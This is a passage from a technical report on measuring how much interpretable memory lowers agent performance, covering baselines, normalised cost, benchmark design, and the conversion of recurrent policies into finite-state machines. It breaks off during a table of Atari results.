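# Measuring the Task-Performance Cost of Interpretable Memory in AI Agents

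## Agent memory and what makes it interpretable

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a program that plays a game, steers a robot or edits a software project. Most agents need some memory of what they have already seen. In many designs, this is a black-box memory, a long list of numbers with no assigned meaning. Researchers have also built interpretable memories, which hold something a person can read, such as a small diagram of states, a list of words or a page of notes. An interpretable memory makes an agent easier to check but may make it worse at its task. This loss is the performance cost of interpretable memory, and published estimates of it range from zero to more than half of the agent's performance.

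### A task that needs memory

MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for training agents, includes a task that mainly tests memory. In the official description, Farama's *Memory*, the agent starts in a small room where it sees an object, such as a ball or a key. It then walks down a narrow corridor that ends in a split, with one object on each side, and has to go to the one that matches the object in the first room. An episode, or complete attempt, ends when the agent reaches either object or runs out of time. The agent earns nothing for reaching the wrong object and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for reaching the right one, so if it succeeds after a tenth of the allowed steps, it earns 0.91.

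*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes reinforcement learning as an agent learning by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the highest expected return. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, which in the corridor is just the reward at the end. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

The corridor is hard because it is partially observable, meaning that the current observation does not reveal everything the agent needs to act well. The agent sees only a patch of seven by seven tiles. Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023), who trained several agents on this task in *Semantic HELM*, point out that this view never includes both the first object and its match. If the agent stands at the split with a ball on its left and a key on its right, its view is the same whichever object the first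 room held. A memoryless agent, which acts on the current observation alone, has to treat the two cases alike. If they are equally common, it picks correctly half the time, and its expected return falls from 0.91 to about 0.46. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) states that under partial observability a memoryless policy is "suboptimal in general", though Paischer and colleagues found six other partially observable MiniGrid tasks that a memoryless policy can solve.

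The corridor agent needs to remember only one fact from its walk, ball or key. Such a summary is called a belief state, which is what the agent's history implies about the hidden state of the environment. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) cites a classical result from 1965 that an exact belief state contains everything an agent needs to act optimally. A readable memory therefore need not reduce performance, and in the corridor a note reading "ball" would be enough. Any loss comes from the difficulty of getting an agent to write the right note and use it.

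### How a recurrent network stores the past

The usual way to give a reinforcement-learning agent memory is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), in *DRLViz*, lay out the process for an agent that navigates a 3D world built on the video game Doom. At step *t* the agent receives an image of 112 by 64 pixels. Several layers of the network reduce the image to a list of features, *f*ₜ. The network then combines these features with the old hidden state to produce the new one:

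*h*ₜ = Ψ(*h*ₜ₋₁, *f*ₜ)

Here Ψ is a function with learned parameters. The hidden state *h*ₜ consists of 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A final layer turns *h*ₜ into a probability for each of five movements.

In this agent, Ψ is a gated recurrent unit (GRU). At every step, the network computes gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each old value to keep and how much to replace with new content. The other common choice is the long short-term memory (LSTM), which has more gates and carries a second vector. In the corridor, either network has to update its vector differently for a ball than for a key, preserve that difference during the walk, and use it to choose "left" or "right" at the split.

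Training rewards only the final choice, so it doesn't specify where or how the network stores this fact in the vector. The difference between "ball" and "key" might be stored in a single number, or in a slight shift of sixty numbers that also vary with position, heading and elapsed time. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) attributes the difficulty of reading such a memory to its many continuous values and the complicated gating that updates them. The amount of memory adds to the difficulty, since an episode in the Doom world can last 525 steps and produce 67,200 numbers.

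### Visualising, converting and designing a memory

One approach is to leave the agent unchanged and build better tools for inspecting it. DRLViz shows the agent's hidden state as a heat map, with time on the horizontal axis and one row for each of the 128 numbers, next to the images the agent saw and the actions it took. It works from recordings of a trained agent, so it doesn't affect the agent's behavior or performance.

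Visualisation gives only tentative readings of an agent's memory. Jaunet and colleagues asked three experts to use the tool. One of them found that one of the 128 numbers in the agent's memory was negative until a piece of green armour came into view and positive from then on, and he interpreted it as a flag meaning "has seen the green armour". In other episodes the same number responded to red armour, so he changed his reading to "has seen armour", then added that it also encoded having picked up the green armour. After two corrections, his reading of this one number was still a guess. Jaunet and colleagues treat such findings as hints to be tested statistically outside the tool.

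Conversion turns a trained black-box memory into a readable one. Koul and colleagues recorded the hidden states of a trained recurrent network, then trained a second, small network to compress each one into a short code of −1, 0 and +1 and to rebuild the original from that code. They inserted the small network into the hidden state's path, and did the same for the observation features. The memory can then take only finitely many values, so a person can draw it as a finite-state machine. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes how an agent runs on such a machine: it begins in a fixed initial state, moves to a new state as each observation arrives, and outputs the action attached to that state. A machine for the corridor would need separate states for "walking, saw a ball" and "walking, saw a key".

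If the inserted network rebuilt every hidden state perfectly, behaviour would not change. In practice it makes small errors, so the converted agent may act differently and score lower. This affects task performance only if the machine replaces the original network. If the original network keeps acting and the machine is used only to explain it, performance is unchanged, and the concern is whether the explanation is accurate. Milani and colleagues object that this line of work changes the agent and then treats the result as equivalent to the original.

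The remaining option is to give the agent a readable memory from the start. Semantic HELM (Paischer et al.) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the words closest to what the agent currently sees, and stores those words in the agent's memory. In the corridor task, it mostly stored the ball as "miner" and the key as "narrow". The agent still solved the task because it only needed two different words. A person reading the log could see that the agent had stored something different in each case, but would be unlikely to guess that "miner" meant a ball. A memory can therefore be readable without being understandable, and testing whether it is understandable requires people or at least a proxy for them.

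Building interpretable memory into an agent can reduce performance because the restriction applies while the agent learns. Converting the memory after training avoids this problem. Koul and colleagues could not train high-performing agents with finite-state memory from scratch on Atari games, but ordinary recurrent networks learned those games, and most of the trained networks could then be converted to near-equivalent finite-state machines. So good readable memories existed for these games, but training under the restriction failed to find them.

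### Memory in language-model agents

*Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an agent built on a large language model in the same terms, as a system acting under partial observability, with an explicit memory added. A full-history agent has the simplest such memory. It keeps every past action and observation in its context, the text the model processes before it produces its next output. If the corridor were a text game, the line "you see a ball" would still be in the context when the agent reached the split. But the history and the computation needed to process it grow with every step, and on long tasks the history eventually exceeds what the model can process at once. Designers therefore look for something shorter to keep.

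Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, sort the options into three forms according to where the information sits:

- Token-level memory consists of separate units outside the model that a person can inspect and edit. The definition covers image and audio tokens too, but most systems store plain language, hence the plainer name text memory. In the corridor it would be a note reading "first object: ball".
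- Latent memory sits in the model's internal representations, as hidden states, cached computations or compressed vectors. It is the closest relative of the GRU's 128 numbers.
- Parametric memory sits in the model's weights or in an added set of weights. Storing a new fact in the model's own weights means training it again, and Hu and colleagues consider this form better suited to broad domain knowledge than to working memory. A corridor agent would have to retrain somewhere between the first room and the split.

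Hu and colleagues see a trade-off in this scheme. They write that text memory is typically transparent, easy to edit and straightforward to interpret, while latent memory is hard to read but may perform better because it preserves fine detail that a written summary drops. They say latent memory "prioritizes performance and scalability over interpretability". If they are right, readable memory more or less inherently lowers the performance of language-model agents. Their argument is plausible, but they infer the tasks each form should suit "in an ideal setting" from its properties, not from an experiment that tests the same agent with each kind of memory and holds everything else fixed. The claims about interpretability and performance therefore both still need testing.

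The claim about transparency is less safe than it looks, since "Miner" is text and still misleads. Lidayan and colleagues had language models maintain a written belief state and found the results interpretable on inspection. But in two question-and-answer games, Gemini 2.5 Pro copied every answer into its notes, which grew longer than the full history they were supposed to replace and so left a reader with no less to get through.

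### Why the size of the cost matters

With a readable memory, an engineer can check whether the crucial fact was ever stored, correct a wrong entry by hand, or trace a bad decision to the note behind it. These benefits justify a one-percentage-point drop in the success rate almost anywhere, but if readable memory halves the success rate, it makes sense only where inspection is a firm requirement. Most people would then do better to keep the black-box memory and visualise it.

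Both situations occur in the literature, sometimes within one paper. When Lidayan and colleagues replaced the full history with a written belief state, performance fell by up to 58% with DeepSeek R1, 50% with DeepSeek V3, and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three. On a collaborative coding task, training a model with rewards for the information content of its notes cut the gap from 21% to 8%. The performance loss from written memory evidently varies with the model, its training, and the task, so a designer who relies on a figure from a different model or task could easily make the wrong choice.

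An accurate figure can also fail to measure what it seems to measure. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) gives an example that requires most of the terms used to judge such comparisons. The agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world, most of which is out of its view, and the reward shrinks with every step.

The *baseline* is the agent that others are compared with, here a small network without memory. An LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of test maps, compared with 58.9% for the baseline. These percentages are averages over 30 seeds. A *seed* is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run, including the network's initial weights, and different seeds give different results. The individual LSTM runs had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. A *hyperparameter* is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update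 moves the weights. The learning rate made a large difference for another network in the study, which averaged 62% success over the course of training with the best of three rates and 12% with the worst.

The LSTM led by 25 points, apparently because of its memory. An *ablation*, which disables one component to measure what it contributes, seemed to support this. With longer training and a new set of maps, the LSTM reached 95.0%, compared with 67.0% for a version whose hidden state Reveron-Fonseca erased before every step.

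But the comparison had two *confounds*, differences between the agents, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. The LSTM was about four times the size of the baseline, and it could use its hidden state to count steps, which helps when the reward depends on time. Extra size alone made little difference. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the current time step to a memoryless network of the LSTM's size, however, that network reached 91.7%, only 3.3 points behind the LSTM, so most of the apparent value of memory came from knowing the time step.

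In the corridor task, the reward shrinks with time by the same formula, so a clock may help there too, but the agent can't use it to work out whether the first room held a ball or a key. When measuring how much interpretable memory lowers performance, any difference between the agents besides readability is a possible confound. An interpretable agent may score below its baseline because its memory is readable, because that memory is smaller, or because its developers tried only one learning rate for it and twenty for the baseline.

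## How the cost is defined, and on which tasks it can appear

The basic measure of the cost is a subtraction. Researchers train an interpretable agent and a baseline on the same task, average each one's return over many episodes, and take the difference:

raw cost = baseline return − interpretable agent's return

If the baseline earns 90 points and the interpretable agent earns 80, the raw cost is 10 points, or about 11% of the baseline's return. This result depends heavily on which baseline and task the researchers chose.

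### Choosing a baseline

There are four natural baselines, and each gives the subtraction a different meaning.

- With a memoryless agent as the baseline, the difference measures how much the readable memory helps. The "cost" should come out negative.
- With a black-box memory, it measures the price of readability, provided the two agents match in everything else.
- With a full-history agent, it measures what the agent loses by condensing its past. A language-model agent's full history is already readable text, so the losses of up to 58% that Lidayan and colleagues measured come from summarising and not from readability as such.
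- With an agent that observes the full state, it measures everything lost to partial observability, sometimes including information that no memory could recover.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) published enough returns in *POPGym Arcade* to try all four on one task. They trained a memoryless network and seven kinds of black-box memory on ten small video games, at three difficulty levels and with five seeds each. Every game has two versions with the same rules. In the fully observable version, the screen shows everything the agent needs, and in the partially observable version, some of it is hidden. One game is a form of Battleship, in which the agent moves a cursor over a grid and fires at hidden ships. The partially observable version shows a hit or miss mark only for the tile under the cursor, so the agent has to remember where it has already fired.

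One of the seven memories is the MinGRU, a simplified GRU. It can stand in for an interpretable design here because the arithmetic is the same, though it isn't interpretable itself. On the easy level of partially observable Battleship, it scored 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Baseline | Baseline return | Raw cost of using the MinGRU |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| Linear recurrent unit (LRU), another black-box memory | 0.67 | 0.16 |
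| Transformer, which looks back over stored past steps | 0.13 | −0.38 |
| Memoryless network that sees all the marks | 0.70 | 0.19 |

A paper could therefore report anything from a gain of 0.38 to a loss of 0.19 for the same agent on the same task, depending on the baseline. The transformer is the closest of these baselines to a full-history agent, and it had access to enough of the past to beat the memoryless network. It scored lower than that network, so it must have trained badly; having more information does not always make a baseline stronger.

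For someone deciding whether to adopt a readable memory, the useful comparison is with the agent they would otherwise deploy, usually one with the best black-box memory available. If the black-box baseline is weak, almost any readable design will appear to lose no performance.

### The cost as a share of what memory adds

A raw cost can also be small because memory hardly matters in the task. *Remember what you did?* (2026) gives an example from robot control. A simulated robot has to push a T-shaped block to a target, and the current image shows everything it needs. An agent with memory succeeded in 98% of 50 trials and a similar agent without memory in 94%, a difference of two trials. In a variant, the robot has to visit each of three targets once and can't see which ones it has visited. There the figures were 94% and 56%. Replacing the memory with a useless one would give a raw cost of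 about 4 percentage points on the first task and 38 on the second.

One way to correct for this is to divide the loss by what the black-box memory was worth in the first place:

normalised cost = (black-box return − interpretable return) ÷ (black-box return − memoryless return)

This report introduces the ratio, which is not a standard measure from the literature. The ratio is 0% if the readable memory does as well as the black box and 100% if the readable memory does no better than having no memory.

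Two invented cases show why it helps to compare the loss with the points that memory adds. Suppose the memoryless agent scores 40, the black-box agent 90 and the interpretable agent 80. The interpretable agent loses 10 points, which is 11% of the black-box return and 20% of the 50 points that memory adds. Now suppose the scores are 88, 90 and 89. The interpretable agent loses one point, which is about 1% of the black-box return and could fairly be called negligible on that measure, but is half of the two points that memory adds.

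The two measures can rank results in opposite orders. In Wang and colleagues' version of CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and after the first step it sees only arrows for the velocities. On the easy level, the LRU's return was 0.99, the MinGRU's 0.87 and the memoryless network's 0.86. On the hard level, the returns were 0.95, 0.54 and 0.31. Replacing the LRU with the MinGRU loses 12% of the return on the easy level and 43% on the hard one, but the normalised cost is 92% on the easy level and 64% on the hard one. The MinGRU's score on the easy level is high mainly because a network with no memory can do almost as well there.

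The ratio can exceed 100%. On the easy level of Breakout, the MinGRU scored −0.27, the memoryless network −0.01 and the LRU 0.49, which gives a ratio of 152% because the MinGRU did worse than the network without memory. If the black-box agent fails to beat the memoryless one, the ratio is meaningless. It is also unstable when memory adds little. In the 88, 90 and 89 case, if each average had a standard error of half a point, the 95% interval for the one-point loss would run from about −0.4 to 2.4. The data would then be consistent with both no cost and the loss of memory's entire benefit. The normalised cost is best reported with the three returns used to calculate it.

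### Why the cost can be zero

The classical result on belief states means that a readable memory can cost nothing in principle. In exact form, a belief state is a list *b* that gives a probability to every possible hidden state *s*. After the agent takes action *a* and sees observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new list:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ O(*o* | *s*′) × Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* moves the environment from *s* to *s*′, and O(*o* | *s*′) is the probability of seeing *o* in *s*′. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

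One example is RockSample, a classic task in which a rover must find out which rocks are worth sampling. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the rover's sensor is always correct when the rover is next to a rock and correct 75% of the time at the greatest distance. Suppose the rover starts with even odds on rock 3 and gets a "good" reading from the greatest distance. Its belief that the rock is good rises to 75%. A second such reading, if its error is independent of the first, raises it to 0.75² ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²) = 90%. The rover can then replace both readings with the note "rock 3: 90% likely good" with no loss.

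The argument starts at the last step of the episode, where each action's expected reward depends on the past only through the probabilities in *b*. One step earlier, an action's value is its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next belief. The current belief *b* determines both, because it fixes the probability of each next observation and so of each next belief. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so two histories that lead to the same belief have the same best action, whether the agent stores that belief as a vector, a table or a sentence.

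Whether the cost can appear on a task depends on whether some short, readable summary serves as well as the full belief. Such a summary may exist even when the exact list of probabilities is far too long to read. Tao and colleagues also use a form of Battleship with ships of length 5, 4, 3 and 2 on a 10 by 10 grid, which allows up to 484 million layouts. A picture of the grid with every past hit and miss marked determines the probabilities of all those layouts, and a person can take it in at a glance. Other short summaries leave out information that the full belief contains. For example, a rover that recorded only its latest reading for each rock couldn't distinguish 75% from 90%, because it would store the same thing after one "good" reading as after two.

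### Why the measured cost can be negative

A measured cost combines several effects. Let *J*\* be the best return any agent could achieve on the task. An actual agent's measured return is

return = *J*\* − *F* − *L* + *e*

where *F* is the loss from the memory's format, meaning the gap between *J*\* and the best policy that such a memory allows. *L* is the learning loss, because training rarely finds that best policy, and *e* is chance variation between training runs. Subtracting the interpretable agent's return from the black-box agent's gives

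raw cost = (*F*ᵢ − *F*ᵦ) + (*L*ᵢ − *L*ᵦ) + (*e*ᵦ − *e*ᵢ)

with *i* for interpretable and *b* for black-box. Unequal resources, such as a larger network, longer training or more careful tuning for one of the agents, enter through *L*. The format loss can't fall below zero for either agent, but any of the three differences can, and so can the total.

*F* was small and *L* was large for the finite-state machines that Koul and colleagues could obtain by conversion but not by training from scratch. The opposite can happen when a restriction makes learning easier. The robot agent in *Remember what you did?* summarises its past actions in an LSTM. The agent generalised worse when the rest of the network received the LSTM's continuous hidden state, so the designers replaced each hidden state with the nearest entry in a fixed-size codebook, which helped. Nobody can read the codebook entries, but a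 memory limited to a finite set of values is much like a finite-state machine.

Researchers can isolate the format loss by filling in the memory themselves. If a corridor agent that receives the correct note "ball" or "key" at every step scores as well as the black box, then the format is adequate, and any loss in the ordinary agent comes from learning to write the note or to use it. If the agent scores lower, either the format is inadequate or the agent may not have learned to use a correct note, so a low score is weaker evidence about the format than a high one.

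### Observability Gap and Memory Bias

Wang and colleagues use their paired games to separate two effects that the return alone runs together. For a memory model *m*, let *J*(*m*, full) be its return on the fully observable version and *J*(*m*, partial) its return on the other. Then

Observability Gap = *J*(*m*, full) − *J*(*m*, partial)

Memory Bias = *J*(*m*, full) − *J*(memoryless, full)

The Gap shows how much the agent loses when it has to rely on memory for the hidden information. The Bias shows what adding the memory does to performance when there is nothing to remember. A perfect memory would leave the Gap at zero, and a harmless one would leave the Bias at zero. A negative Bias means that the memory gets in the way, perhaps because it makes the network harder to train. Combining the two definitions gives

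*J*(*m*, partial) = *J*(memoryless, full) + Memory Bias − Observability Gap

Two memories can thus reach nearly the same return in different ways. Averaged over the partially observable versions of all games, the scaled return was 0.471 for the MinGRU and 0.469 for another design, the gated delta network. The gated delta network's Gap was smaller by 0.090, so it was better at recovering the hidden state, but its Bias was more negative by 0.091, which cancelled the advantage.

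The same split works for the cost of replacing one memory with another:

raw cost = (Biasᵦ − Biasᵢ) + (Gapᵢ − Gapᵦ)

On easy Battleship, the LRU earned 0.69 with full observation and 0.67 without, the MinGRU earned 0.63 and 0.51, and the memoryless network earned 0.70 with full observation. The MinGRU's 0.16 cost relative to the LRU is the sum of 0.06 from its worse Bias and 0.10 from its wider Gap. If a readable memory showed this pattern, its designer would know that most of the loss came from poor recall and the rest from a general handicap largely unrelated to what the memory stores. The literature so far has no such breakdown for readable designs, though producing one only requires training each agent on a second version of the task.

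A small Gap is weak evidence on its own, because a model that fails on both versions of a task will also have one. On the hard level of Navigator, where the agent must remember the locations of a treasure and some explosives, the MinGRU's Gap was 0.04 and the LRU's was 0.54. But the MinGRU's returns on the two versions were only 0.13 and 0.09, while the LRU's were 0.94 and 0.40.

Wang and colleagues' main finding is that the average Memory Bias was negative for every memory model, which they call a "memory-induced performance penalty". Tetris has a large influence on this result. The memoryless network scored between −0.21 and −0.57 on it, while the memory models mostly scored near −0.99, with or without full observation. Recomputing the LRU's Bias from the unscaled returns gives an average of −0.04 over all thirty task levels, but +0.02 without the three Tetris levels. The MinGRU's Bias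 stays negative without Tetris, at −0.06. The penalty is therefore real for some memory models, but for the best one, the LRU, it comes from Tetris, which none of the memory models learned to play.

Wang and colleagues also found that in a fully observable game, where only the current screen matters, the trained agents' estimates of future reward still depended on screens from much earlier in the episode. They call this *value smearing*, and it persisted under two other training algorithms. It also made the agents fragile, since noise in a single past frame could change the chosen action 50 or even 100 steps later. A readable memory that holds only a few relevant facts might avoid this problem, so its measured cost could be negative because of a real advantage. They didn't test any readable memories, so this is a guess.

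Their experiments with memory size suggest different remedies for the two losses. A larger recurrent state tended to narrow the Gap, while stacking too many memory cells worsened the Bias. They compared memories with recurrent states of the same size, and acknowledge that matching by parameter count or training time could have changed the ranking.

### Testing whether memory can help

A task can reveal the cost of a readable memory only if memory is useful for that task. Tao and colleagues call a task *memory-improvable* if agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less, with other factors roughly equal. To test this without a memory agent, they train a memoryless agent on the partial observations to get a performance floor, then train an agent on fuller observations to get a ceiling. If the two are far apart, a memory that recovers the missing information could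 improve performance. If they are close, either the missing information doesn't matter or something else limits both agents.

They applied the test more carefully than is usual in this field. On the T-Maze, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate and one other setting for each standard agent, with five seeds each, then reran each agent's best combination with 30 seeds. They report 95% confidence intervals.

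The T-Maze is simple enough to calculate by hand how much memory can improve the return. A signal at the start indicates whether the agent should turn up or down at the end of a hallway. The correct turn earns 4 and the wrong one −0.1. Ignoring the discount for time, an agent with perfect memory earns 4 and an agent that guesses earns (4 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 1.95 on average. Perfect memory therefore adds 2.05 points, just over half of the best possible return, so a defective memory could cause a large drop in return.

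Tao and colleagues' benchmark has eleven tasks, including two sizes of RockSample, Battleship, two mazes and several simulated robot tasks. All eleven tasks passed, and the three memory-based agents they tested scored between the floor and the ceiling, as expected if the agents were using memory to recover hidden information.

Some widely used tasks are poor tests of memory. A common way to make a robot-control task partially observable is to hide either the positions or the velocities of the joints. On many of these tasks, including the simulated walking robots Ant and Walker with velocities hidden, recurrent agents with partial information outscored memoryless agents that saw the full state. The full state contains all the relevant information, so the recurrent agents can't have won by recovering more of it. They were probably easier to train into good controllers. If the score on such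 a task fell after someone swapped in a readable memory, the drop would therefore be weak evidence about memory.

The ceiling should be a score that an agent with memory could reach. In Battleship, an agent that sees the ships' positions can sink them without a miss, and no memory could match that. Tao and colleagues therefore set the ceiling at the average score of a computed policy that makes the best use of past hits and misses. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by designing each partially observable game so that the full history is almost always enough to reconstruct the hidden state. In their game Skittles, each falling block is visible on only half of the steps, but it crosses 11 tiles before reaching the agent, so the chance that it shows up at least once is 1 − 0.5¹¹, or more than 99.9%.

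The condition that other factors be roughly equal is hard to meet. For RockSample and the two robots with hidden positions, Tao and colleagues used a recurrent network for the ceiling because it learned better than a memoryless one, but they used a memoryless network for the floor, so the gap between the two also includes the effect of architecture. Training settings affect scores too. In one maze, scores generally improved when they ran 256 copies of the environment in parallel instead of 64, though the total amount of experience was the same. Earlier researchers, using other benchmarks, had concluded that memory doesn't help in games like Battleship, which Tao and colleagues attribute to a lack of tuning.

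### Ceilings and floors

Even if memory matters for a task, the task may be so easy that a mediocre memory works as well as a good one. When the black-box agent and the readable agent both succeed every time, the measured cost is zero, and it would still be zero if the readable memory were somewhat worse.

*Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using tasks without an upper limit. In the original version of the game Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees ten movement commands and then carries them out in order. In the endless version, it sees one command and executes it, then sees a second and executes both, and so on until it makes a mistake. Each correct move earns 0.1, so an agent that remembers more commands earns a higher return. The change reversed the ranking of two black-box memories, a transformer and a GRU. The transformer did better on the finite version of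 Mortar Mayhem and learned faster on one of the other two finite games, but the GRU did much better on all three endless games. Testing only on the finite games would therefore have led to a different conclusion about which memory to use as the baseline.

Tasks can also be too hard to show a cost. In Wang and colleagues' card game AutoEncode, the agent must replay a sequence of cards in reverse. Almost every agent earned about 0.25, including the memoryless network, and scores barely changed when the cards stayed on the screen. No agent had learned the task, so there was no memory benefit to lose. Tao and colleagues left a third maze out of their benchmark because all three of their memory-based agents struggled with it.

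### Tasks that fit inside the memory window

Many agents keep a few recent raw observations in addition to the memory being tested. For example, a language-model agent might keep its last ten messages in full and summarise the rest. If every fact the task requires is still in those ten messages when the agent needs it, even a useless summary will not lower its performance.

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, give a way to check for this. They define the *correlation horizon* of an event as

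ξ = *t*ᵣ − *t*ₑ − Δ*t* + 1

where the event starts at time *t*ₑ and lasts Δ*t* further steps, and the agent needs the information at time *t*ᵣ. The agent's context length *K* is the number of past steps it can process directly. If ξ is at most *K*, the information is still in view, which they call short-term memory. If ξ is greater than *K*, the agent has to store it somewhere else. A task tests only long-term memory if its *shortest* horizon is longer than *K*.

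They worked out the horizons of several standard tasks, and the ranges are wide.

| Task | What the agent must use later | Shortest horizon | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym RepeatPrevious, easy | an observation from a few steps back | 5 | 5 |
| Mystery Path | safe and unsafe tiles on an invisible path | 8 | 26 |
| POPGym Autoencode, easy | a sequence of cards, in reverse | 2 | 104 |
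| Mortar Mayhem | a list of movement commands | 38 | 218 |
| Memory Maze, 9 by 9 | where things are in the maze | 28 | 1,000 |
| ViZDoom-Two-Colors | a colour seen earlier | 2 | 2,055 |

An agent with a window of 30 steps could handle all of Mystery Path without long-term memory and none of Mortar Mayhem.

Cherepanov and colleagues show how this can mislead on the MiniGrid corridor task. They trained a transformer agent with a window of either 22 or 14 steps. When the corridor length varied, giving horizons of 7 to 22 steps, both agents had high success rates, so the shorter window seemed to do no harm. When they fixed the horizon at 22 steps, the agent with the 14-step window failed. The shorter horizons may have hidden this failure in the varied test. As a rough estimate, if all horizons from 7 to 22 were equally common, half would fit in a 14-step window, and an agent that got those right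 and guessed on the rest would succeed 75% of the time with no long-term memory.

Horizon length can also change which black-box memory looks best. On the T-Maze, Cherepanov and colleagues compared an LSTM with a transformer, both trained on recorded episodes. The LSTM could handle hallways much longer than those it had trained on, while the transformer failed once the hallway was longer than its context window. But when the training hallways were long, the LSTM no longer learned reliably. At a training length of 300, it succeeded 87% of the time and the transformer 100%. At 600 and 900, the LSTM's success rate collapsed.

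### Tasks where the memory has to change

In the corridor and the T-Maze, the agent stores one fact and keeps it to the end. Many practical tasks also require an agent to replace outdated facts. For example, a coding agent's note that a test fails becomes wrong once the agent fixes the bug. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests of whether agents can make such replacements.

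Shchendrigin and colleagues' Endless T-Maze joins several T-Mazes in a row. Each corridor starts with a new left or right signal that cancels the previous one, and an episode succeeds only if the agent takes every turn correctly. An agent that guesses would succeed half the time with one corridor, 12.5% of the time with three and about 0.1% of the time with ten. They compared several black-box memories and a memoryless network, with ten training runs per setting and 100 test episodes per run. One of the memories, Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM), keeps traces of past inputs that fade at fixed exponential rates, whereas an LSTM learns when to forget.

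With one corridor of random length up to 10 steps, the LSTM and FFM both succeeded every time, so the normalised cost of replacing the LSTM with FFM was 0. With three such corridors, the LSTM succeeded in 98% of episodes and FFM in none, so the cost was 100%. The cost did not appear when all three corridors were exactly 10 steps long. FFM again succeeded every time, presumably because its fixed rates of forgetting suited the regular timing. Neither memory is readable, but a page of notes could fail in the same way if the agent adds new entries without deleting old ones.

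The LSTM's success seems to depend on its gates. A plain recurrent network without gates did much worse, and a GRU, which has fewer gates, performed between the two when the corridors were longer than in training. This matters for readable designs because a text memory has no built-in forgetting, so the model has to select which lines to delete.

The second test, Color-Cubes, gave less useful results. The agent has to find a cube of a given colour on a small grid while other cubes jump to new places. In the simplest mode, with one cube, FFM and two other memories succeeded every time, and the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time. Using the LSTM as the black-box baseline there would give FFM a large negative cost. In the two harder modes, which require the agent to update a map of three cubes, every agent scored zero. These modes may become useful as agents improve, but they can't yet be used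 to measure the cost of any memory.

### Checks before accepting "no cost"

A finding that readable memory costs nothing is informative only if the task could have exposed a cost. That requires at least the following:

- A memoryless agent of similar size, with equal tuning and access to the current time step, scores well below the black-box agent. Some Atari games fail this check because a policy can do well while ignoring its observations, as do some grid-world and 3D tasks that researchers have used to demonstrate readable memory.
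- The black-box agent scores clearly below the maximum and clearly above the minimum. If it succeeds every time, the task needs a longer or endless version.
- The agent needs information from further back than any window of raw observations it keeps, in every episode and not just in the longest ones.
- The uncertainty in the measured cost is small compared with what memory adds. If memory is worth 4 points and the confidence interval for the cost extends 5 points either way, the result fits both a perfect memory and a useless one.
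- If the agent will have to revise facts in real use, the task makes it revise them too.

The corridor task passes the first check because a memoryless agent can only guess. Whether it passes the third check depends on the length of the corridor and the agent's window. It fails the last check because the object in the first room never changes.

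## Converting a trained network's memory into a finite-state machine

Koul and colleagues knew of no earlier work that converted a trained control policy's memory into a finite-state machine, and their 2018 study is still the obvious source on how much performance the conversion loses. On four of six Atari games, the converted agent matched the original network's score or came within three points of it. On the other two, it lost between a fifth and a half of the score.

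### From network to machine

For each game, Koul and colleagues trained a GRU with a hidden state of 32 numbers, then recorded its hidden states and image features as it played. They made some of this play noisy to vary the recordings. After a random number of steps, the agent began to make random moves 30% of the time.

The networks that compress these recordings into codes of −1, 0 and +1 are called autoencoders. One handles the hidden states, with 64 or 128 digits per code, and the other handles the image features. The usual activation function, tanh, is steepest at zero, so units rarely settle there. Koul and colleagues replaced it with

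φ(*x*) = 1.5 tanh(*x*) + 0.5 tanh(−3*x*)

The slope of φ at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, which makes 0 a stable value. Rounding to the nearest digit has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based training gets no signal through it. The solution was to leave the rounding out when computing gradients.

Koul and colleagues next placed both autoencoders inside the network, a step they call quantised bottleneck insertion. To reduce the errors this introduces, they fine-tuned the resulting network on recorded play to give the same action probabilities as the original network. They did not use the game's reward in this fine-tuning.

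The finite-state machine comes from running the converted agent, listing every distinct code, and recording in a table which memory code followed which after each observation. One table for Breakout had 1,898 memory states and 1,874 observations. A standard minimisation algorithm then merged states that lead to the same actions, which reduced the table to 8 states and 30 observations without changing the score.

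Koul and colleagues tested the method on small tasks for which they knew the best possible machine in advance. The agent had to report a hidden mode. One version of the task required only the current observation, another only memory, and a third required both. Across the three versions and four combinations of code sizes, the method recovered the exact machine in 11 of 12 cases. In the other case, which was on the version that required both, the machine had 50 states instead of 10 and an accuracy of 98%. Either autoencoder alone caused no errors in that case, so the errors came from their combined inaccuracy.

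### Scores on six Atari games

The ranges in this table cover four combinations of code sizes.

| Game | Original network | After insertion | After fine-tuning | States in minimal machine | Actions depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 3–4 | observations |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | neither |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 24–33 | memory |
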